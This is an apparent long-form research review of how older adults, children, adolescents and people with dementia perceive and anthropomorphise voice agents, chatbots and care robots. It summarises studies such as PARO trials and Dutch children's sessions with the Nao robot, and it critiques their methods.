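Cohn and colleagues studied 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77, who all knew they were using an automated system. Each participant submitted 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The system introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Participants then rated the system on five scales, such as machine-like to human-like and unconscious to conscious, for a combined score out of 25.

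Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, anthropomorphised the system more than average, scoring it 0.47 points above the overall mean. Millennials scored it 0.46 points above, Generation X was close to average, and Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, scored it lowest, at 1.14 points below. The system's use of "I" made no difference to the score, but hearing a voice raised it by about half a point, with no sign that the effect differed between generations.

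Several of the age effects weakened when Cohn and colleagues controlled for education, race, ethnicity and gender. Generation Z's low combined score and Baby Boomers' higher one remained, as did the effect of voice, but Millennials no longer stood out. On the separate scales, only Generation Z's lower rating of consciousness was still significant, and older participants' higher ratings for human-likeness, lifelikeness and competence lost significance.

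Older adults found the system more human-like, but this did not make them more likely to believe it. Baby Boomers and Generation Z rated its answers as less accurate than the other two generations did. Older participants were more likely to say they would check answers about health and medication against another source, but less likely to say this about cooking or travel.

### Ageing, birth cohort or familiarity

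Older adults might recognise artificial voices less well because of ageing itself, because they grew up with different technology, or because they have less experience of AI.

The link with prosody is the best evidence that ageing, rather than generation, explains the difference. It offers a plausible mechanism, and the same link among younger adults suggests that it does not come only from comparing two generations. But the evidence that older people process prosody less well in these experiments also comes from comparing people of different ages, not from following the same people as they grow older. The Max Planck Society's *Human or machine?* reports that researchers at one of its institutes keep finding that older adults hear synthetic voices as more human, and quotes one of them, Pauline Larrouy-Maestri, as saying "we want to understand why".

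A cohort explanation fits some of the ratings that Cohn and colleagues collected. Generation Z stood apart, but scores did not rise steadily across the three older generations, as they might have if ageing gradually changed how people see machines. Grouping people by generation also fitted the combined score better than using age in years, but age in years fitted the human-likeness rating better. A cohort difference in these ratings may not carry over to detecting AI, because participants knew they were rating a machine.

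The evidence on familiarity is mixed. Familiarity was associated with higher accuracy in the speech-to-speech test, and in the study by Zhao and colleagues, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's written answers. But in Herrmann and Cui's experiments, younger and older adults reported similar experience with voice assistants, and this experience did not predict how well they recognised AI voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that experience with information technology did not help players of the original listening game either.

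Practice does not seem to help much. In the newer game, which revealed the right answer after every clip, accuracy was 67 percent in the first five rounds and 71 percent among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make listeners any better at telling those voices from real ones.

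All these age comparisons are cross-sectional, meaning that they test people of different ages at about the same time. Everyone who is 70 in 2026 was born in about 1956, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of being 70 from the effect of being born in 1956. Researchers can measure familiarity separately, but a rating from 0 to 10 is a crude summary of decades of using technology.

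To separate ageing from cohort, researchers would need to test the same people again years later and compare them with new groups of the same ages. They would also need to reuse the original recordings, because otherwise accuracy might fall only because the voices had improved. For now, ageing is the explanation with the best direct evidence for voices. Familiarity may contribute, and the role of cohort is largely unknown.

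### Phone calls and voice agents

A company that uses a voice agent should not rely on older customers to notice from its sound that it is a machine. It should tell them at the start of the call. Turning up the volume is unlikely to help them recognise an artificial voice, but they do need to hear the notice, so it should be clear, slow and easy to repeat. (A voice that sounds plainly synthetic might also help.)

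The disclosure notice should be for callers of all ages, not only pensioners. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), adults in general identified an AI voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time. Companies also often don't know a caller's age, and many older people are better at telling AI from human than many younger ones.

Warnings about fake voices are a poor substitute for disclosure because they may make people doubt real ones. From the first version of the listening game to the second, accuracy on fake voices barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious, not worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech. By these figures, though, listeners also became worse at telling real voices from fake ones (d'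 fell from about 1.2 to 0.9), perhaps because the newer game included many more modern systems.

Disclosure also does not protect people from criminals, who will not announce that a voice is fake. Listening tests may be a poor guide to how people handle scam calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most of these tests use short clips without context, whereas a scam call comes with a story and usually some pressure. The voice may also imitate someone the listener knows. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to people who know the original speaker well, but its experiments used only unfamiliar voices. Hanging up and calling the relative or the bank on a known number is safer than trying to judge the voice.

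There is no good reason yet to label written chat differently for older adults. The answers about health and medication suggest that many older people would make good use of a notice. For example, a 75-year-old woman who knows that advice on how many tablets to take came from a machine may well check it with her pharmacist.

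## Children: understanding what a talking machine is

A four-year-old may correctly say that there is a computer in the kitchen speaker and still ask whether it gets bored at night. Adults understand that a computer can't get bored, get hungry or miss people, but young children may learn the word years before they learn this. In that case, telling them again that it's a computer won't help, because they don't yet understand what kind of thing a computer is.

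Children seem to recognise a machine well enough when they can see it. In *Dancing with a Robot*, a 2025 experiment in which children danced with a costumed robotic arm, 12 of them told the researchers it was some kind of robot. Some children still attributed human-like thoughts and feelings to it. It is much less clear how often children would notice a machine if nobody had told them about it, because in the studies below they could see the machine or knew they were dealing with one.

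### Animism and what came after it

Piaget studied childhood animism, the habit of attributing life or mind to inanimate things. *The Re-Enchanting Machine* places it mainly between the ages of two and seven, when, according to Piaget, children judge from few cues and prefer magical explanations to mechanical ones.

Cognitive scientists now see animism less as an error than as a sensible first guess. If something responds to you and you can't see why, it is reasonable to suppose that it does so on purpose. A smart speaker gives a child evidence for that guess every time it answers. *The Re-Enchanting Machine* cites studies suggesting that contact with social robots may slow the usual decline of animism, but these studies observed children only once or for a short time, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

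Piaget's stages end with children counting only organisms as alive, but they do not establish what children think has a mind. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research in which children made friends with robots and credited them with psychological capacities, even though they understood that robots are not alive. These children thought a robot could have a mind and still be something that people build and control. A ten-year-old who has reached Piaget's last stage may therefore still think that a smart speaker has feelings.

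Children also attribute different capacities to different machines. *Theory of AI Mind* (Dietz, Outa and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir of children aged 4 to 11. The children thought that Amazon's Alexa could think and feel but could not have physical experiences such as hunger. They thought that a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner had physical experiences but no mental states, and that Nao, a small humanoid robot, had emotions and intentions. Perhaps they were judging by what each machine does, inferring thought from Alexa's speech and physical sensation from the Roomba's movement.

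These beliefs fade with age, though unevenly. In three studies with 415 participants, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom found that children on the whole thought robots had a mental life and moral standing, but older children tended to deny that robots could feel. Their view is therefore closer to that of the American adults surveyed by Chen and colleagues, who rated language models far higher on remembering and knowing than on feeling hunger, fear and joy.

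### Ages three to six

Dietz and colleagues tested how children reason about smart speakers by adapting the false-belief task instead of asking for their opinions. In this standard test, a child predicts what someone with outdated information will do. In their video, a man called Scotty tells Paisia, the smart speaker in his office, that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then goes to the dining room and tells a second Paisia that it is "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". He returns to the office and asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song.

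In one version of the video, the two Paisias were women. The first had not heard about the spider, so she should play "The Wheels on the Bus". In the other version, they were smart speakers with the same voice. Speakers in one home usually share information, so the one in the office should play the new song. Most of the 57 adults answered this way, and owning several speakers made no detectable difference.

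The 131 children, aged three to eight, treated the smart speakers just like the women. By age five, they expected each speaker to keep believing what Scotty had told it. Among the oldest children, those with several smart speakers at home seemed to be starting to answer differently, but the statistical test did not confirm this.

Dietz and colleagues conclude that children first make sense of conversational AI by using what they know about people. This may be right, but the task can't establish it. A tape recorder in the office would also play whatever song Scotty had recorded on it there, so a child who thinks the speaker is an ordinary machine with its own memory will give the same answer as a child who thinks it has its own mind. The children clearly didn't understand networks, so a girl who tells a secret to the speaker in her bedroom may not expect the one in the kitchen to have it too.

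In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked children what a machine could do. (The journal version, published in June 2026, is titled *Young Children's Anthropomorphism of an AI-Powered Conversational Agent*.) They invited 23 children aged five and six to make up stories in three sessions of up to ten minutes, one with an AI character, one with a parent and one with both. The character was Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4, greeted each child by name and supposedly lived in the nearby mountains. Only two children had used ChatGPT before, but 21 had used a smart speaker.

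After the last session, a researcher asked the children yes-or-no questions about Fluffo's abilities and their parent's. The table gives the average number of "yes" answers out of five.

| Capacity | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Having emotions, such as happiness and sadness | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
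| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The children clearly distinguished Fluffo from their parents, but they still gave it most of the capacities on the list. Some of these answers were fair, since the program took in their speech and built it into the story. Others are harder to interpret. Young children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, and the researchers did not ask about anything without a mind, such as a lamp, to measure this tendency. They also did not ask whether Fluffo was a machine. A child who said that Fluffo could be sad may have meant that it could be sad as a story character like Eeyore is.

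Kim and colleagues also measured brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to track changes in blood oxygen. They had usable recordings from 18 children. The main result was in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with thinking about other minds. Children who attributed more powers of perception to Fluffo showed more activity there when they were alone with it (r = 0.68) and less when their parent joined in (r = −0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent can explain what the chatbot is doing, which leaves the child with less to work out.

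This study gives little support to that idea, though it is plausible. With 18 children, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.68 runs from about 0.31 to 0.87, so the link could be anywhere from modest to very strong. The session with both partners was also always the last one, when Fluffo was no longer new and the children may have been tired.

A further problem is that the researchers calculated brain activity in each session relative to the child's own average across all three, so a child who was above average in one session had to be below it in another. Because perception scores were unrelated to activity in the parent-only session, a positive correlation in one of the other two sessions would more or less guarantee a negative one in the other. The two correlations are therefore close to being a single result.

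The study also can't show whether a parent's presence changes what a child believes, because the researchers asked about Fluffo's mind only once, after all three sessions. It does suggest that children don't mind having a parent there. When asked whom they would choose for another story, 10 of 20 picked Fluffo and their parent together, six picked Fluffo alone and three picked their parent alone. To test the effect on belief, researchers could randomly assign children to meet the chatbot with or without a parent and question them straight afterwards. With 100 children in each group, they would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

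### Pretending and believing

*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), describes two children aged five and six who played with an AI stuffed toy. They named it Gremmy, tied a bow around its ear and put it to bed beside their stuffed animals. When its battery ran low, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began to search the house. He may have thought that Gremmy needed him, or he may have just wanted to keep the toy working.

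Children also put ordinary teddy bears to bed and say the bears are tired. A girl who does this doesn't hold a false belief about her bear, and she would probably be alarmed if it showed signs of life. Dietz and colleagues note that children attribute mental states to puppets too. So caring for a talking toy, or reasoning about its beliefs, does not show that a child has mistaken it for a living thing.

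Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that children willingly suspend disbelief and are not confused about reality. Their example is a child who can say that humans programmed the chatbot but still asks for its favourite colour. This reading is reasonable for older children, but only eight of the studies contributed to it, and few of the 35 included children under six. A child who asks a chatbot for its favourite colour may sincerely think it has one. The review also describes children who explained a chatbot's silence by saying that it was hungry, tired, scared or even dead, and it is hard to tell from such remarks whether they were playing.

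The setting may affect whether a child believes in a talking machine or is playing make-believe. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a paper on children's companion robots, cites research in which children believed in unfamiliar beings more readily when they met them in a realistic setting than in a fantastical one. Fluffo the red panda came with a story about living in the mountains, which encourages make-believe in a way that a kitchen speaker a father uses to time the pasta does not.

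To separate pretence from belief, an experimenter could wait until the game is over and ask, "Is Gremmy really tired, or are we just pretending that he's tired?" She should ask the same about the child's teddy bear and about a real dog that has just come back from a long walk. A child who says that the dog is really tired and the bear's tiredness is pretend has understood the question. If he says that Gremmy is really tired too, he probably believes it, but if he says that Gremmy's tiredness is pretend, he was probably playing. Half the children should hear the two options in the opposite order, in case some just repeat the last one.

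Sometimes a child's own wording gives the answer away. One of the children who danced with the robotic arm said, "if he was a person, he would like be a bit confused?" The "if" suggests that this child was imagining the robot's feelings and did not believe in them. (Adults make believe with chatbots as well.)

A third possibility appears in two studies in Jayathilake and Ma's review, which found children who saw a chatbot as made by people but able to think for itself. These children were not pretending, and their belief about thinking was not plainly wrong. It would be better to ask them about specific things an adult can check, such as whether the toy can see through a closed door, whether it needs to eat and whether anyone else can find out what they tell it.

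### Ages seven to eleven

From about the age of eight, children change their minds about a robot after hearing that it is a machine, but what they hear seems to matter. Van Straten and colleagues describe three earlier experiments in which an explanation made little difference. In one, children felt just as much companionship with a robot after researchers had explained its technology and let them control it. In another, children watched someone program a robot and learned how it worked, yet still credited it with feelings and free will. In the third, *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (2016), Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues introduced the robot either as a friend or as a machine. The introduction did not change how children rated the robot's mental abilities. The researchers had expected any effect to wear off as children responded to the robot itself.

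Van Straten and colleagues suspected that these explanations had covered the wrong facts. Telling a child that people built and programmed a robot gives her no reason to doubt that it has a mind if she thinks such a machine can have one. The researchers therefore told children what the robot lacked.

In one study, 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine played with a Nao robot for about 12 minutes. The robot asked about their favourite colour, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she explained how the robot differs from a person in intelligence, self-consciousness, emotion, identity and social understanding. After the story, for example, she told them that someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand. The other children heard unrelated facts, such as which creatures often appear in fairy tales. The robot's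 words were the same for both groups.

The children who heard which capacities the robot lacked saw it as less alive, less human-like and less similar to themselves than the other children did. They also trusted it less and felt less as though they were with another person, but they felt just as close to it.

In a later experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10 (*Transparent robots*, 2023), the robot itself told the children that it was a machine and which capacities it lacked. This time both trust and closeness fell. Perhaps children take such a statement more personally when it comes from the robot, but the two experiments used different children and did not compare the two speakers directly.

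The best guess at present is probably that children need to hear what a machine can't do, and that explaining how it works doesn't help. This matters for the wording of notices for children, but no single experiment compared the two kinds of explanation. The experiments also differed in when children heard the explanation. In the 2020 experiment they heard it repeatedly during play, while in at least two of the earlier ones they heard it before or after. A fair comparison would interrupt both groups equally often, telling one how the machine works and the other what it can't do.

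The children may also have simply repeated what they had heard. After a dozen reminders that robots lack human abilities, an eight-year-old knows which answer the adults expect. Researchers could test whether he understood by asking about something nobody had mentioned, such as whether Nao would mind spending the school holidays in a dark cupboard. They could also ask again a week later, because a child who understood should be able to work out the answer even if he has forgotten the experimenter's words.

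Younger children may get less from a chatbot's disclaimers, such as "As an AI language model...". Jayathilake and Ma found evidence that children recognise these only from about the age of seven, but this rests on two studies, and hardly anyone has studied younger children. A plainly artificial appearance may not help much either, since ten studies in the review described children who treated trees, emus, cartoon cats and a lagoon as human-like because these characters held a coherent conversation.

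### Adolescents

There are good figures on how many older children use AI, but almost none on whether they understand what it is. For *Talking to machines*, a report from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. They found that 78 percent had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT and 8 percent had used an AI companion such as Character.AI. Teenagers were more likely than children aged 10 to 12 to have used an assistant (87 percent compared with 64 percent) or a companion (10 percent compared with 6 percent). Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17 percent had used a companion.

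The sample came from an online panel that recruited children through their parents, so it may not represent Australian children perfectly. The survey also left out Siri and Alexa, which are among the first talking machines children encounter.

Fifty-four percent of the users had used these tools for personal or social reasons. For example, 22 percent had chatted about their feelings or problems, and 17 percent had used one to hang out or talk about their interests, "a bit like a friend". Users aged 10 to 12 were more likely than teenagers to have done the latter (21 percent compared with 15 percent). Forty-five percent of users said that an AI tool had at some point made them feel liked, valued or accepted.

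The survey did not ask whether children had ever mistaken an AI for a person. Thirty-six percent of users said they had felt confused by one of these tools, but confusion was one item in a list of emotions, and a child could have chosen it after an unclear explanation of fractions. Five percent reported that a tool had suggested it was the only "person" who really understood them, but this does not show whether any of them believed it.

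A common claim is that adolescents know a chatbot is a machine but are swayed by its simulated empathy anyway. *The Re-Enchanting Machine* offers a developmental explanation. It argues that at ages 13 to 17, young people can reason about other minds almost as well as adults, but their impulse control and sense of long-term consequences are still maturing. They might therefore become more attached to a chatbot than they would approve of on reflection. The paper presents no new data on this and acknowledges that long-term studies are missing.

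The claim holds only if adolescents know they are talking to a machine, the simulated empathy changes what they feel or do, and they are acting on something they would reject if they thought about it calmly. For the problem to be specific to their age, they must also be more susceptible than adults.

The best evidence on feelings comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), another study led by Pilyoung Kim. In it, 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents read two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored his or her ideas. Both conversations labelled the replies as AI-generated. In one, the chatbot was warm and wrote, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other, it stated that AI has no feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone.

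Among the adolescents who expressed a view, 67 percent preferred the warm chatbot, 14 percent the neutral one, and 19 percent liked both equally. On five-point scales, they rated the warm one as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30), emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83) and somewhat more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64), but not reliably more helpful. So an "AI" label does not stop a warm style from appealing to adolescents, which matters for any law that relies on reminding minors that they are talking to a machine.

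The other parts of the claim remain largely untested. Participants read someone else's conversation instead of chatting themselves, so the study can't show that a warm chatbot changes what adolescents do. The researchers did not ask participants whether they believed the chatbot really cared. They measured human-likeness with scales such as "fake" to "realistic" and "communicates poorly" to "communicates clearly", so a reader could give a well-written chatbot high marks while still seeing it as a machine. Among parents, 53 percent preferred the warm chatbot, so its appeal is not limited to adolescents.

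Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the neutral one, each by roughly half a standard deviation. Kim, Xie and Yang suggest that these adolescents may be more at risk of relying on a chatbot. But an anxious 13-year-old might well prefer a warm reply from anyone, and choosing between two short transcripts is very different from depending on a chatbot.

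The two chatbots also differed in tone and in honesty about feelings, so it is impossible to tell which difference put adolescents off the neutral one. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing four versions of a live chatbot, each warm or neutral in tone and with or without a plain statement that it has no feelings. They would first check that each participant knew the chatbot was a machine, then record whether she followed its advice. A week later, when the quarrel at school had passed, they could ask her whether she thought the chatbot had cared about her and whether she was glad she had listened to it.

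## People with dementia: what they take a care robot to be

Dementia covers several diseases, including Alzheimer's, that damage the brain over time and affect memory, reasoning, mood and behaviour. Most people who develop it have known for decades what a machine is and what it can't do, which a four-year-old has yet to learn. They have difficulty applying this knowledge to the robot in front of them.

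Dementia impairs the ability to remember what someone has just said. Suppose a care worker puts a robot cat on a woman's lap and explains that it is a robot. The woman understands, and strokes it anyway. Half an hour later the cat is still on her lap, but she may no longer remember the explanation.

She then has to work out again what the cat is. Its fur and purring suggest an animal, while its stiff ears and the fact that it never gets up suggest a machine. If she can still check a first impression against the evidence, she will soon reach the right answer each time she forgets it. Dementia can weaken this ability as well as memory, and a false belief is most likely to last when both fail.

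Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants and use dual-process theory to explain why people with dementia may believe a robot is alive. On this account, a purr or a facial expression prompts a fast, automatic judgment that the robot is alive, and the judgment stands unless slower, deliberate reasoning corrects it. The balance between the two may shift with the situation, so the same person might recognize the robot as a machine on one occasion and not on another. This explanation is their interpretation of other researchers' observations, and they have not tested it.

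### Robot cats and dogs in Swedish care homes

For *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (Persson, Thunman and colleagues, 2024), researchers spent about 100 hours in five Swedish care homes that already used robot cats and dogs. They recorded conversations with 44 care workers and 15 residents, and filmed about 200 minutes of encounters with the robots in two of the homes. The cats meow, purr, stretch and raise a paw when someone presses the sensors under their fur. The dogs bark, turn their heads and have a simulated heartbeat.

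The researchers sorted the encounters by whether the resident seemed to think the robot was alive and whether she responded with positive or negative emotion. They found all four combinations.

Viviane believed the robot cat was alive and was happy with it. She cuddled it in her wheelchair, invited it to sleep in her bed and told it to stay indoors because of the rain. She noticed that it didn't move, which might have revealed that it was a robot. But she concluded that it was a very calm cat, which let her go on believing it was alive.

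Another woman also thought the cat was alive, but its meowing distressed her. A care worker said the woman worried each time that the cat was hungry, in pain or in need of help. After the staff switched off the sound, she was content to stroke the cat and feel it purr.

Harry seemed to realise that the cat was artificial and liked it anyway. He refused to pick it up in case he lifted it wrongly, and pointed out that it only looked straight ahead. He told the researcher that such cats were "not mobile, but they're still great".

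A care worker called Lucia told Dora at the start that the cat was a robot. After stroking it for a while, Dora noticed that its ears felt oddly like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet, and Lucia played along. When Dora looked more closely and realised that the cat wasn't real, she was hurt and asked, "But why are you tricking me?"

Dora's case is the clearest example of someone being told that a robot is a machine and apparently forgetting it within a single session. She then worked it out for herself, so she could still check her belief against evidence. But she may never have taken in Lucia's explanation in the first place. The researchers also heard the story second-hand, from a colleague of Lucia's.

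Some of the other classifications are doubtful, because the researchers inferred what residents believed from what they said and did. Harry and Stig are the two examples of residents who enjoyed a robot they knew to be artificial. But Harry called the cat "poor thing" and asked it whether it was kind, and few people talk about a machine that way. Stig laughed at a barking robot dog, but a fellow resident later told the researcher that Stig thought it was real. Paul said that the cat could scare anyone. Persson and colleagues count him among those who thought it was alive, but acknowledge that his remark doesn't settle the matter.

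One resident, Elisabeth, asked "Is it alive?" when a care worker called Flora showed her the robot cat. Flora let her explore it without answering. Elisabeth then asked whether it peed indoors, and Flora assured her that "he" did not. When Elisabeth asked the cat if it was hungry, Flora said that he didn't eat. Elisabeth was soon chatting to it and stroking it behind the ears. Nobody had told her that it was a robot, so her behaviour is no evidence of a poor memory.

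Knowing that a robot is artificial can be unpleasant too. Eva dismissed the cat as "too childish" and insisted that she had never used it, although a researcher thought he had seen her playing with it the day before. She may have forgotten, or felt embarrassed in front of visitors. Care workers described other residents who took the offer of a robot as an insult, as if someone had handed them a doll.

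Persson and colleagues conclude that residents' emotions do not depend in any simple way on whether they think the robot is real. Their examples are enough to establish this, even if one or two belong in a different category. They do not report how common each combination was, so nobody can tell from this study whether Viviane's contentment is more typical than Dora's hurt. (Whether staff should correct a resident like Viviane is a separate question.)

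### Beliefs that change from day to day

Several studies reviewed by Wang and colleagues found that a person's view of a robot changed. In a Swedish pilot study by Gustafsson, Svanberg and Müllersdorf, one participant recognised a robot cat as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others. Caregivers told Thunberg and colleagues that most residents understood their robot pets were not real, but often came to believe they were real when the robots moved.

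People with dementia may lose track of the fact that a robot cat is a robot for different reasons. If they know it on Monday but believe on Tuesday that the cat is alive, they may have forgotten. If they change their minds the moment the cat stretches, they probably haven't forgotten, because little time has passed. More likely, the movement overrode what they knew or led them to judge afresh without drawing on it. A daily reminder might help with forgetting, but when the movement is this convincing, switching off the movement might be the only thing that helps.

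Some people with dementia seem to see a robot animal as both real and not real. Bradwell and colleagues quote a resident who felt sorry for a robot cat with "two broken legs" and added, "Good job it's not real!" She may have been joking or playing along. Wang and colleagues warn against treating affection or concern for a robot as proof of a false belief, because people without dementia respond the same way.

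Most of the studies don't report whether anyone told participants that the robot was a machine, so we often can't tell whether participants had forgotten. Only seven of the 26 described how staff or researchers first introduced the robot. In four, they introduced it as a robot, in two they left its nature open, and in one they presented a baby-like robot called Hiro as a human baby. In that last study, by Sumioka and colleagues, staff had led a woman with severe dementia to believe Hiro was a baby, so when it cried she repeatedly tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy.

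In five of the 13 studies that described what staff said during sessions, staff also made remarks that made the robot seem alive, such as that it was saying hello. None of the 26 studies reported explaining to participants afterwards what the robot was. A resident who thinks that a robot is alive may therefore have heard that it is a machine and forgotten, never heard this, or heard staff talk as if it were alive.

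### Two robots through their users' eyes

A humanoid robot might be harder for people to identify than a cat, because it talks. Casey, Barrett and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people with dementia for *The Perceptions of People with Dementia and Key Stakeholders* about MARIO, a white, wheeled robot 1.5 metres tall with large animated eyes and a touchscreen. MARIO played their favourite music, showed them family photographs and read them the news. Over about two months, eight people used it in the community in Britain, 20 in an Italian hospital and ten in an Irish care home.

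Many of the people with dementia called the robot "he" or "she" and described it as a friend. Some told it "Don't worry pet" when they thought something was wrong with it. One woman in the Irish home asked, "Where did the man with the music go?" When she heard that MARIO was in the dayroom, she said she would have gone if she had known.

She may have thought MARIO was a man, or she may have known it was a robot, forgotten its name, and said "the man" as people say "the woman" for the voice in a car's navigation system. Casey and colleagues present her remark as a sign of the relationship between people and the robot, and do not say whether anyone asked her what she meant. An Italian patient's comment that MARIO was "like a friend" is easier to interpret, since "like" suggests a comparison.

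These interviews are weak evidence of how often people with dementia mistake a talking robot for a person. Thirty of the 38 had mild dementia, and all of them had the capacity to consent to the research. A researcher supervised the sessions. MARIO often failed to understand speech in noisy rooms, so residents in the Irish home frequently had to tap its screen, which was a strong reminder that they were dealing with a machine.

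MARIO may have appealed to participants partly because it was a machine. They liked that it didn't criticise them, and one resident said she felt bad about asking staff for help. She could ask a robot the same thing five times without worrying about being a nuisance.

For *IT'S MY BUDDY* (2019), Hung and Chaudhury interviewed and filmed ten patients with dementia who met PARO, the robot seal, in a Canadian hospital. The patients compared PARO to a buddy and called it a conversation piece. Hung and Chaudhury conclude that the robot helped the patients connect with other people.

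Wang and colleagues quote conversations from what appears to be a fuller account of the same research. A staff member introduced PARO to a patient called Max as a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. When it looked at him and cooed, Max asked whether it liked him, and he eventually decided that it did. Staff had encouraged this by telling him they thought so. Max had therefore heard that PARO was a robot and that it liked him, and he could have believed both.

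Another remark from the hospital is harder to classify. While scratching PARO's tummy, a patient said, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." The patient clearly knew about the batteries, but "not dead yet" might mean that PARO was alive, or it might be a joke about how much charge was left.

### The seal and the plush toy

Trials have mostly measured whether robots improve people's mood and behaviour. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, the largest trial of PARO up to that time, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in south-east Queensland. They randomly assigned whole facilities so that residents in one group wouldn't come across another group's robot or toy. Nine facilities (138 residents) received PARO, ten (140 residents) received a plush toy, and nine (137 residents) continued with usual care. The toy was a PARO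 with its robotic features disabled, so it looked and felt the same.

The participants averaged about 85 years old and had substantial cognitive impairment, with an average score of roughly 7 out of 30 on a screening test. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave each resident either PARO or the toy, with the same scripted introduction. The resident could use it freely until the assistant collected it after 15 minutes. On average, residents took part in about 26 of the 30 PARO sessions or 24 of the 30 toy sessions.

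Researchers filmed the residents before and during some of the sessions and measured how long they looked at the object, talked, or showed emotions or agitation. Care staff also rated how agitated each resident had been over the previous two weeks. The table gives the reliable differences over the ten weeks as Cohen's d. A dash marks a comparison that was impossible because usual care involved no object.

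| Outcome | PARO against toy | PARO against usual care | Toy against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the object | 0.61 | – | – |
| Talking | 0.29 | – | – |
| Pleasure | Not reliable | 0.20 | Not reliable |
| Less time with a neutral expression | Not reliable | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Less agitation on video | Not reliable | 0.12 | Not reliable |
| Less agitation in staff ratings | Not reliable | Not reliable | Not reliable |

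PARO's movements and sounds attracted attention. If the scores followed a bell curve, there would be about a 67 percent chance that a randomly chosen resident with PARO looked at it longer than a randomly chosen resident with the toy looked at the toy. The effect on talking was smaller, and PARO did not reliably increase how much residents handled the object or used it to engage with other people.

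It is less clear whether this lifelike behaviour made residents feel better. PARO produced more pleasure and less agitation than usual care, while the toy did not reliably do either. But PARO was not reliably better than the toy on these outcomes, so the trial does not prove that the robotic features were responsible. The trial also does not rule out a benefit from those features, because the 95 percent confidence interval for PARO's advantage over the toy in pleasure ran from slightly below zero to more than its measured advantage over usual care.

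In the first week, residents with PARO showed considerably more pleasure than those with the toy (d = 0.59). By week five the gap was no longer reliable, perhaps because the novelty had worn off. Five weeks after the sessions ended, no benefit remained from either PARO or the toy.

Residents with PARO also showed somewhat more anger than those in usual care at weeks one and five. The videos suggested that the anger came from a small group and was not directed at PARO. Some of these residents were annoyed, for example, that a session had interrupted what they were doing or that someone had taken PARO away. Moyle and colleagues still list anger as a possible adverse effect, and conclude that a soft toy can be a reasonable choice when money is short.

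Comparing PARO with a motionless toy seal shows what movement, sound and responsiveness add, but it is an imperfect test of whether people benefit because they think PARO is alive. One resident might think the toy is a sleeping seal, and another might enjoy watching PARO move because she finds it a clever machine.

In a further analysis of the 138 residents in the PARO group, those with less severe cognitive impairment showed more pleasure at week ten, though severity explained only about 7 percent of the variation. Less impaired and less agitated residents also looked at PARO more. This pattern is weak evidence against the idea that pleasure came mainly from mistaking PARO for an animal. If it did, and more impaired people made this mistake more often, one might expect them to show more pleasure. The evidence is weak because people with severe dementia may respond less to almost anything.

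### A humanoid, a seal and a dog

A live dog offers another comparison with a robot, because a resident who believes the dog is alive is correct. In *Social robots in advanced dementia*, Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues (2015) introduced two robots and two Labradors into therapy sessions at a Madrid nursing home. The robots were PARO and NAO, the small humanoid that van Straten and colleagues used with children. In the Madrid sessions, NAO spoke recorded phrases while a therapist controlled it from an Android device.

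The therapists held sessions of 30 to 40 minutes twice a week for three months. The trial had two phases, about a year apart:

- In the first phase, 38 residents had ordinary therapy, 33 had therapy with PARO and 30 had therapy with NAO.
- In the second phase, 32 residents had ordinary therapy, 42 had therapy with PARO and 36 had therapy with a dog.

Most of the residents had moderately severe or severe dementia. In the first phase, apathy fell in both robot groups and rose slightly in the ordinary therapy group. On one apathy scale, the average score went from 45.1 to 41.5 with NAO, from 48.4 to 44.7 with PARO and from 43.2 to 44.4 with ordinary therapy. There was no such difference in the second phase, either for PARO or for the dog. Quality of life became slightly worse with PARO and better with ordinary therapy.

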